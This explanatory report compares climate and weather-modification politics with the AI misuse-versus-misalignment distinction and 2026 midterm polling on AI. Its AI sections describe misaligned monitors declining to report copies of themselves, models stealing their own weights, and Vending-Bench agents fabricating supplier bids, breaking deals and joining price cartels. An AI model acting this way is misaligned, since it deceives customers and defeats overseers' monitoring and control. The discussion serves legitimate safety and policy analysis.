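In 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases together threaten public health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to the threat. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. In July 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind it, and on the same day the Department of Energy published a report by five researchers chosen by the energy secretary, Chris Wright: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer.

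They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet and that people have added a lot of it. But they argued that climate models overstate warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that the economic harm may be smaller than people think. They used the 2021 heatwave to illustrate the faults of event attribution.

The National Academies responded in September with their own assessment of the evidence since 2009. They concluded that the finding had been accurate, that the evidence had since become stronger, and that the harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". That same month, a separate group of more than 85 scientists rebutted the Energy Department's authors line by line, which the Academies had not set out to do.

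When the EPA rescinded the finding on 12 February 2026, it had changed its main argument to say that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow it to regulate cars to address global climate change. It also called such regulation "futile". *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post in favour of the repeal, quotes a court motion from about 20 states, several cities and environmental groups that oppose it. According to the motion, the EPA had first based its futility argument on the Energy Department report, then replaced it with a new analysis that the public had never seen. By that time Wright had disbanded the group that wrote the report, and a federal judge had ruled that the department broke transparency law in setting up the group.

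The futility argument concerns the last of the five questions, how much one source contributes. When the website Watts Up With That? (2026) republished Menton's post, it highlighted the figure of 0.007°C of avoided warming, which Menton considers too small to matter or even to measure. The figure may be about right, but the same reasoning would excuse almost every source of emissions, since nearly all are small on their own. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, observing that agencies don't usually solve huge problems all at once. Johansson (2026) reports in *GHG Standards Repeal* that health and environmental groups went to court six days after the repeal, and in early December the case was still undecided.

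In legal documents, opponents have mostly attacked particular links and left the basic physics alone. They partly retreated even on those links when the EPA stopped relying on the report that disputed the science of harm, perhaps because the report's science was weak or because the lawsuit had made it a liability. Some outside critics are similarly selective. Kemp (2025), in *Did Climate Change Do That?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that warming affects the weather but doubts that anyone can reliably attribute a particular disaster to it. Kemp also complains that World Weather Attribution released its Los Angeles study before the fires were out. Speed is a fair concern, but the group's modest 35% figure does not suggest that it was determined to blame everything on fossil fuels.

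In speeches and budgets, the Trump administration has attacked climate science as a whole. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". His administration had already dismissed the people writing the next national climate assessment. In January 2026 The Spokesman-Review reported that it had also dismantled the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. The center's scientists study storms and air pollution as well as climate, so dismantling it also affects research on subjects other than warming.

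The difference probably comes from the audience. A lawyer has to meet a specific legal test before judges and opponents who will check each claim, while someone speaking to supporters does not. Voters don't seem to have fully accepted the broad attack. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reports a survey taken after the repeal in which 74% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, including 76% of liberal and moderate Republicans and 45% of conservative ones. Many Republicans who doubt that humans are the main cause of warming must favour the regulation anyway.

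### Cloud seeding, solar geoengineering and "chemtrails"

On 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River in central Texas flooded and killed more than 130 people in the region. Within a day or two, people online were blaming Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding start-up. Cloud seeding means spraying particles, usually silver iodide, into existing clouds to make them release more rain or snow. Rainmaker had seeded two clouds on 2 July, more than 100 miles from the worst flooding.

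Blaming Rainmaker for the flood is itself a claim about event attribution, and tracing the physical process is enough to reject it. The company released about 70 grams of silver iodide, and the clouds broke up within hours. The flood's moisture came largely from the remains of a tropical storm. Even in suitable clouds, seeding adds 0% to 20% to the rain or snow, according to estimates federal auditors collected in 2024. Seeding can't create a storm two days later in another part of the state.

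Warming is a more plausible contributor. ClimaMeter, a research project based in France, compared similar weather patterns across several decades and found that recent ones brought up to 7% more rain to the area. The comparison took the weather pattern as given, so it can't establish how much more likely the flood had become. But most people were presented only with the question of whether humans had caused the flood.

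The rumour reached politicians who were already writing laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia announced a bill the day after the flood to make weather modification a felony. Tennessee had passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed theirs shortly before the flood. These laws treat three very different things alike:

| Activity | What it is | How far it reaches | Sensible control |
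|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud seeding | Particles that draw more rain or snow from existing clouds | Local, for hours | Licences and public records |
| Solar geoengineering | Reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, for example with sulphur particles in the stratosphere | Potentially global, for a year or more | National and international rules |
| "Chemtrails" | A conspiracy theory that aircraft vapour trails are secret chemical spraying | None, because it isn't happening | None |

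One sentence of Tennessee's law covers both cloud seeding and solar geoengineering by forbidding anyone to release substances into the air to affect "temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Florida's law punishes violations with up to five years in prison and requires public airports to report aircraft fitted with equipment for changing the weather. It also replaced an old weather modification licensing system, which suited cloud seeding, with a control aimed mainly at other things. Supporters of these bills often spoke of chemtrails when they argued for them.

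Solar geoengineering could alter rainfall in countries that never agreed to it, which is a good reason to restrict it, and a state may reasonably prefer a broad ban to waiting for an international treaty. Florida also loses little by banning cloud seeding, since little was done there. But imposing the same penalty on cloud seeding, an old local practice, and solar geoengineering, an untested global one, blurs the distinction between them in law, even by a strict definition of blurring.

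Party alone doesn't explain it. Republicans also run Utah, which spends millions of dollars a year on cloud seeding because it needs the snow for its water supply, so legislators there have a practical reason to know the difference. Even the EPA followed the experts. In July 2025, the month it proposed to drop the endangerment finding, it published web pages in which it distinguished ordinary vapour trails from geoengineering and stated that it knew of no vapour trails made on purpose over the United States to change the weather.

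## What is the difference between AI misuse and misalignment, and do experts accept it?

AI misuse and misalignment differ in who wanted the model to act as it did, and the same model can do the same thing in either case. Cloud seeding and solar geoengineering, by contrast, are physically different, so a legislator who confuses them can look up the difference. Most AI safety specialists distinguish misuse from misalignment, but they have argued for years about how to word the distinction, and a few would drop it.

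### Who or what drives the harm

The AI company Google DeepMind gives the fullest definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by what drives the harm.

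Misuse occurs when a user intentionally instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might use one to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, perhaps by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented the harm. For instance, people might gradually hand over political and economic decisions to AI until they lose control of both.

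"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, even if it couldn't state that reason. A lending model that marks down applicants from minority groups is therefore misaligned, even though it has no plan to harm them. If a chatbot jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment.

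The definitions of misuse and misalignment both depend on what the developer intended, so neither covers a developer who builds a system to do harm. A government that trained a model to hunt down dissidents would be misusing AI in the ordinary sense of the word, but not in DeepMind's. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

### Different controls, and some shared ones

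Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview (Filan, 2025, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*) that the main purpose of the areas is to organise remedies.

| Risk | What drives it | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user with bad intent | Train the model to refuse harmful requests, vet and monitor users, stop thieves from copying the model |
| Misalignment | The AI system's own aims | Give the model better feedback, train it on cases where it might go wrong, restrict and monitor what it does |
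| Mistakes | A complicated world | Improve the model, check its actions before they take effect, introduce it in stages, keep it away from the highest stakes |
| Structural risk | Incentives and culture | New norms and institutions, such as safety standards shared by rival firms |

Monitoring and access control are on the lists for both misuse and misalignment. So are red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. But the same measure can involve different work for each risk. Access control limits which people can use a model when the concern is misuse, and what the model can reach when the concern is misalignment, much as a bank restricts an employee it doesn't trust. A red team testing for misuse acts as a malicious customer, while one testing for misalignment makes the model itself try to cause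 harm.

In another example from Albanie, a company can check a customer's history in the outside world for signs of bad intentions, but a model has no such history. Companies also increasingly need one AI to watch another, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report what it sees, so a monitor that reliably catches human criminals could fail to catch a copy of itself.

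Some cases belong in two areas at once. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Or a misaligned AI might misuse another AI by asking it for dangerous information. Albanie told Filan that the paper leaves the dangers of requests between AIs for later work.

### From "accident" to "misalignment"

Before DeepMind's four areas, specialists commonly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this the prevailing approach in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. "Accident" covered any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, so it included both misalignment and mistakes.

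Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both words draw attention to the last step before the harm. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but so would regulation and liability that changed everyone's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted this structural view to supplement the older pair. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which lists structural risk but leaves it out of the plan because addressing it often requires norms or institutions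 that one developer can't create.

Krueger (2023) went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He considered most existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning risk to humanity's survival or future, to be structural, like climate change. In his view, "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, "misuse" suggests a supervillain, and neither term describes a company that gambles recklessly for profit.

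The replies below Krueger's post were mostly about wording. Rob Bensinger thought "accident" sounds too minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes defended the underlying distinction because he wanted some way to separate an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because they wanted it to. He wrote that ordinary people tended to assume he meant the second, even after he had told them many times that he meant the first. That is one person's experience, but if it is typical, many people thought of AI risk as misuse long before any politician mentioned it.

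The old vocabulary remained in use. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a policy paper published at the end of that year, advised governments to support alignment work that reduces "accident or misuse risks". When Google DeepMind (2025) publicly announced its own paper, it replaced the paper's "mistakes" with "accidents".

### The case for dropping the distinction

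In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed, as a provocation, getting rid of the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He observed that the other speakers at the event couldn't agree on whether there were three kinds of AI risk or four, but they all accepted at least these two.

Ngo's argument begins with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Someone can misuse an agent by giving it a goal and leaving it to work, whereas they would have to direct a simple tool at every stage. Once it has its goal, a misused agent may behave identically to a misaligned one.

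He also argued that the technical work on misuse and misalignment overlaps. Systems that monitor users' requests can also monitor the model's actions. Searching for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, is much the same problem as searching for a model that is only pretending to be aligned. A jailbreak, an input that tricks a model into doing something it should refuse, can come from another AI as well as from a person.

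Ngo thought the actor involved mattered more for policy. People who worry about terrorists making bioweapons often want to restrict open-source AI, which anyone can download. But states have probably made most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have powerful AI even if open models are restricted, so someone worried about states might want more open-source AI to help defenders. The actor also matters for misalignment. A misaligned AI on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces.

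He suggested replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that is trying to grab power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. He argued that most of the time, nobody needs to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge of it.

He is right that once an attack is under way, much of the response is the same whether a user or the model started it. The difference still matters for prevention. If a user ordered the attack, the company can ban that user, and its other customers are no more dangerous than before. If the model started the attack unprompted, banning the user won't help, and every other copy of the model might do the same. The technical safeguards also overlap only partly, since checking customers' identities won't make a model honest and better training feedback won't stop a thief from copying it.

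The argument about actors is convincing, but it supports adding a division while keeping the existing one. A policymaker can ask both whether the danger comes from a state or a terrorist and whether a human or an AI chose the goal. The concept of a misaligned coalition leaves out mistakes and any deliberate harm that isn't a bid for power. It also requires someone to decide which attempts to gain power are illegitimate, and a government's supporters seldom see its attempts that way.

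Ngo had a political reason for wanting a single frame. He suspected that Democrats would worry more about small groups with dangerous AI and Republicans more about large, centralised groups, and he didn't want AI safety to split into two camps. He called this a story and gave no evidence for it. People's views on who holds power legitimately probably follow party more closely than their views on who gave an AI its instructions, so his single frame might make the split he feared more likely.

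### When fixing one risk worsens the other

Merging the categories could also hide a conflict between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that alignment research may reduce the danger from AI systems while increasing the danger from the people who control them. An AGI would be an extraordinarily capable helper to a dictator, but only if it reliably obeyed him. Bensinger had made a related point in reply to Krueger, classing the case of a would-be dictator who fails to align his AI as an accident risk because his intentions don't matter if the system won't carry them out.

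Some philosophers think this conflict exists by definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because it depends on the "alignment target", the group whose goals the system follows. If the target is one company, the system may harm everyone else, but if the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there are no outsiders to harm. Alignment can also be "static", meaning that the system shares its owners' present goals but won't adopt new ones when they do. Static alignment would make a long scheme harder to carry out, though the system could become misaligned as its owners' goals changed.

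Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think a trade-off is likely in practice, because common alignment techniques can steer a model towards almost any behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A responsible company rewards harmless answers, but someone else with enough access to the model can use the same method to reward harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that the matter is speculative and that they considered only a few techniques.

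The size of the trade-off also depends on whose wishes the model is meant to follow. In DeepMind's terms, a model that refuses to help a customer make a bioweapon is aligned, because its developer wanted it to refuse. Alignment with a careful developer should therefore reduce misuse by customers. The greater danger then comes from the developer itself or from anyone who steals the model.

Recording the two risks separately helps in deciding what to work on next. Suppose a new training method cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 5%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 12% to 9%, so the method is worth using. But misuse now makes up more than half of the remaining risk, so the next safeguard should probably target it. A single figure for misaligned coalitions would show the improvement but not this shift.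 Ngo could reply that both disasters put a small group in control of everyone else, and that checks on concentrated power would help against either.

Many social measures seem to reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list slower competition between developers, outside risk assessments, clear liability and checks on customers. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it lets more people misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a similar tension between controlling access to AI and distributing it widely, and warns that a remedy for one bad outcome may make another more likely.

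### An agent that commits fraud

Suppose the owner of an online shop puts an AI agent in charge and tells it to make as much money as it can. The agent starts taking payment for goods it never sends. The owner finds out only when customers complain.

| Scheme | How it classifies the fraud | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | An accident, because the owner didn't want fraud | The owner asked for fraud |
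| DeepMind's four areas | Misalignment, if the agent knew the goods would never arrive and its developer wouldn't have wanted that | A faulty stock list would make it a mistake, and an order to cheat would make it misuse |
| Structural view | Partly a result of competition, if honest shops can't survive | The shop had no rivals to keep up with |
| Misaligned coalition | Possibly a coalition of owner and agent | Whether cheating shoppers counts as grabbing power |
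| Alignment target | Misalignment with an owner who wanted honest profits | An owner who was happy with the fraud would make the agent aligned and the customers victims of misuse |

The choice of label affects what people should do next. If the owner ordered the fraud, the AI company should close the account and the police should investigate. If the agent chose it, every other shop that uses the same agent is at risk, and the developer has to retrain the model. If the stock list was wrong, it needs correcting. If honest sellers can't compete, the marketplace needs rules that bind them all. A payment company that held the money until the goods arrived would protect customers in all of these cases.

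AI models have already behaved like this in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says the agent is scored on the money it has at the end. In one earlier test, the instruction was simply to maximise the final bank balance, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In a 2026 run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

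Misalignment, as Shah and colleagues define it, doesn't require rebellion, so a model can be misaligned even if it is only obeying orders. One of their examples is a trading agent that is rewarded in training for making money and penalised for insider trading only when someone catches it. The agent may come to "honestly believe" that its fraud is legitimate, but they still count it as misaligned because the cause lies in how the developer trained it. Their definition therefore doesn't depend on the line between obedient and rebellious AI, which Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) calls "dangerously irrelevant" for agents, on the grounds that an AI told to maximise profits might decide to get rid of regulatory oversight.

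The simulations also suggest how a structural risk could develop. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that performed worse than its predecessors after giving up most of their deception, although it still sometimes joined price cartels. Honesty may not fully explain the decline, since the model also did worse on a different test, Blueprint-Bench 2. But if businesses choose agents by how much money they make, developers have an incentive to tolerate some cheating, which no single shop owner can change.

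### How settled was the distinction?

By the time candidates began campaigning on AI, specialists in its most serious risks commonly treated misuse and misalignment as separate problems. Ngo's remark about his fellow speakers is good evidence of this because he was arguing against the distinction, but it covers only one event. Barak still listed the two separately in 2026. However, the people in these debates are mostly safety researchers and philosophers, and AI experts as a whole might agree less.

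They agreed much less about what else belongs on the list. Barak adds the concentration of power in a few hands and a shift of global power towards authoritarian countries. He also includes a "hot mess", in which many failures add up to a disaster with no single cause, and guesses that this is the most likely way for AI to turn out badly. The forum post *Alignment is not all you need* argues that discussions of malfunctions, misuse and misalignment often overlook problems of coordination, power and economics.

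Experts also disagree, more fundamentally, about what misalignment is. Shah and colleagues treat it as a property of the AI system, so in principle an expert could find it by examining the model alone. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) treats it as a question of governance about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. On that view, no laboratory test could settle whether the shop's agent was misaligned, because the owner and the customers want different things from it.

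Two experts could therefore know every fact about the fraud and still classify it differently, so a politician who calls it misuse hasn't necessarily blurred the distinction. Clearer signs of blurring would come from cases on which nearly all experts agree, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a bioweapon, or a model that copies itself to another computer without being told to.

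## Has the difference between misuse and misalignment survived AI's entry into election campaigns?

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which AI was a prominent issue. Candidates talked mostly about data centres, jobs and the power of technology companies. There is little sign that they asked voters to consider whether a person or the AI system itself would cause a disaster. Specialists still distinguish misuse from misalignment, but it is harder to say what has happened to the distinction among voters, because most of them had probably never heard of it.

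### Four predictions from earlier hazards

The histories of GM crops, nuclear waste, vaccines and climate science suggest four predictions about AI.

| Prediction | Earlier case behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One label will cover both misuse and misalignment | European law put a one-letter gene edit and a bacterial gene under the word "GMO" | Voters and politicians name the two risks separately or ask for different remedies |
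| A visible local object will stand in for both | People blamed a cloud-seeding company for a flood in Texas | Opponents of the object care only about its local effects, and their views on AI have no bearing on it |
| The parties will divide over blame and remedy before they divide over mechanism | Many Republicans turned against school vaccine requirements while still approving of the vaccine | The parties disagree as much about how AI could cause harm as about who should control it |
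| The line will last where the law attaches different duties to its two sides | The Montreal Protocol set separate controls for CFCs and halons | Officials enforce the separate duties as if they were one, or the line lasts just as well without any law |

Climate change fits the third prediction poorly. The American parties are further apart on what causes warming than on whether it is happening, so parties can divide over a mechanism too. An election can't test the fourth prediction, which is about AI statutes and codes.

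Anyone who draws up this list in late 2026 already knows how the midterms went, so the predictions deserve less credit for being right than if they had been published in 2024.

### What made early AI bills partisan

Some of the best evidence on how politicians approached AI dates from before the campaigns. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also followed debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. The survey's response rate was very low, at about 2%, and Republicans were overrepresented, making up 65% of the sample but only 54% of all state legislators.

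They describe four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can turn it into a party dispute. One is how politicians define the problem. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor then argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box". After he dropped the bias requirement, the bill passed unanimously.

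The choice of policy tool can also trigger partisan disagreement. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race of the people they considered and hired.

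Who testifies also matters. When Colorado considered rules for AI in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for big changes, and twelve civil rights and consumer groups testified for it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. The next year, six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. The two bills differed in many other ways, so the witnesses may not explain the votes.

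The last trigger is the existing policy area to which politicians attach a bill. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept the fight over it from being only about policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of choice "subsystem shopping". It resembles the venue changes that Baumgartner and Jones describe, except that campaigners choose a subject rather than an institution.

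In this study, legislators of both parties agreed most easily about AI's risks in general. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that leaving the problem vague may help pass a first law. If they are right, blurring distinctions can delay partisan sorting, and experts who insist on precise ones could make it happen sooner.

Their own cases don't quite support that worry, though. The complaint about the black box was fairly precise, and it united the parties. The complaint about racial bias was no more precise, but it was already part of an old argument between them. The parties' response seems to depend on whether one of them already owns the problem, and in 2022 neither owned misuse or misalignment.

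### One label for many worries

By 2026 the political vocabulary of AI was very broad. The news publication Transformer tracked campaign spending by AI-focused super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) and sorted them into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) reports that the pro-innovation groups spent $27.9 million and the pro-safety groups $44.4 million. She argues that these labels hide very different factions.

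The label "pro-safety" covered two camps. The network around Public First, which received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic, thinks that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its developers need binding rules. It backed candidates in both parties. The groups Gage calls AI Populists, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance wants to make the AI industry's money "politically toxic", yet it shares the "pro-safety" label with a network funded largely by an AI company.

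The label therefore separates people who want to restrain the industry from people who don't, and it groups concerns about misuse and misalignment together. That suits a coalition that needs votes, as the strategic explanation would predict. But Transformer chose the heading, not the groups, and it needed a simple way to sort a list of donors, so the label is better evidence of how people report on AI politics than of what the factions believe.

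Public First and its main opponent, the Leading the Future network, did little to teach voters the difference between misuse and misalignment. Their super PACs spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI.

Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race for the Democrats, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. Curi reports that he wants a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban would apply whether the danger came from the system or from someone using it, so voters can support it without distinguishing misalignment from misuse.

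Pollsters often use questions that are just as broad. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A person could agree because they imagine a terrorist with a chatbot or a machine that nobody can switch off. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that 64% held the view in its title, which is compatible with either fear.

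Three experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, provide better evidence that people can distinguish between worries about AI. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, which remained the larger worry throughout.

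So worrying about one AI risk doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. But Hoes and Gilardi tested the distinction between present and future harms, rather than the one between misuse and misalignment. Misuse can be immediate, as with fraud, or catastrophic, as with a bioweapon, and so can misalignment. Someone could therefore separate present from future harms perfectly without considering who or what caused them.

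The first prediction is therefore right about labels, but nobody has shown that it is right about beliefs. A good test would be to ask people what should be done about a clear case of misuse and a clear case of misalignment. If they proposed checks on customers for both, they would be failing to distinguish the two risks.

In an AI Policy Institute poll, reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% of respondents supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. This doesn't show that voters have lost the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Such a review can test for both dangers, so someone who understood the distinction might also support it.

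### The data centre as a stand-in

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, were the most visible AI issue of the campaign. Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures about data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

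The average margin in these towns' votes was 49 points, according to a headline in Fortune. The towns aren't a fair sample of the country, however, because a measure reaches the ballot only where somebody cares enough to put it there.

Candidates for higher office also campaigned on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions in their platforms. In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she had called "Data Center Darline".

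None of this proves that people opposed data centres because they feared AI. Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, and a resident can object to a higher bill without having an opinion about AI. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, argues that electricity prices are voters' main concern. If such local costs fully explain the opposition, data centres are a separate local hazard with its own remedies, and the second prediction fails.

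The evidence for something more comes mostly from pollsters and campaign advisers. At a *Newsweek* event that Mills describes, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan recalled focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and apparently wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Telling participants that data centres already support services like Netflix did little to persuade them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

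These are anecdotes, but they resemble the 1991 surveys of nuclear waste, in which the word "repository" made respondents think of death and pollution. Time magazine makes the same connection in the headline of Chow (2026), *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The article is mainly about voters' anger over data centres, while the headline describes a backlash against AI. The headline is reasonable, but a reader might conclude that those voters were judging AI in general.

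A data centre is also a poor target for anyone worried about misuse or misalignment. Refusing a building permit neither stops a criminal from using a model nor makes the model more honest. In a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton warned that AI companies can move data centres to other states or countries.

Yet enough local refusals might slow AI down. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. A person could therefore vote against a local data centre to gain time to solve both misuse and misalignment. Few voters seem to have described their motives this way, but such a vote isn't necessarily confused.

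The second prediction was accurate about attention, since a local object became the focus of AI politics. It is still unclear whether that object replaced the other risks in voters' minds or only drew more attention than they did.

### Was AI a major factor for 56% of voters or for 1%?

Two polls taken around the election seem to contradict each other. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found that only 1% said AI drove their vote, which put it last on the list.

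The polls asked for different things. The exit poll let people say that several issues were major factors, while Cygnal's figure counts those for whom AI came first. Suppose that a voter gives each issue $k$ a weight $w_k$, and calls it a major factor if the weight is at least $c$. For AI, the two polls then measure

$$P(w_{AI} \ge c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(w_{AI} = \max_k w_k)$$

A voter might rate corruption 10, prices 9 and data centres 7, and consider anything above 5 a major factor. She would be among the 56% who call AI a major factor but not the 1% who call it their top issue, and both figures could hold if most voters were like her. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI.

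Cygnal's work for Republicans doesn't explain the difference, because NBC's own October poll found that just 3% of voters considered AI data centres the country's most important issue, as Reason points out. The same gap therefore appears within one broadcaster's polling, as Wlezien's model of the "most important problem" question would predict. When asked such a question, people may also choose the cost of living over an issue linked to electricity prices.

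Reports of the exit poll disagree on what voters were rating. Gage describes it as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Reason both use the narrower "AI data centers". Under either wording, someone worried only about a substation near their home could have said yes. The 56% doesn't measure how many people voted with misuse or misalignment in mind, and that number may be very small.

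People can rank AI low as an issue and still have opinions about it. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Hashim judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures, which fits both polls.

### Where the parties disagree

The parties are almost equally concerned about AI in general. GZERO Media reports that about half of each is more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They differ more when pollsters ask what to do about it, as in a May survey by Fox News (2026) and one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

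| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 | GZERO Media |
| Protecting the public interest is the priority | 83% | 77% | 6 | Fox News |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Star-Telegram |
| The US should coordinate with other countries on regulation | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 | Fox News |
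| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

Consistent with the third prediction, the gaps between the parties are small on concern and larger on remedies. But different pollsters asked these questions at different times, so differences of a few points mean little. Majorities of both parties also agree on the last question, which has the widest gap.

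Answers to that question reflect both what people want done and whom they blame. Republicans who say the government has done too little are criticising a president of their own party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that the government would regulate AI effectively. Trust in the CDC shifted in a similar way after Kennedy took charge of it. If the presidency changes hands, this gap may narrow or even reverse without anyone changing their mind about AI.

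Partisan attitudes to AI companies have diverged faster. In the Axios Harris rankings of corporate reputation, Democrats and Republicans held similar views of AI companies in 2024 (Washington Times, 2026). By 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while Republicans' views had improved. The Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI is an obvious possible cause, and the timing fits Zaller's account, in which voters take cues from political elites.

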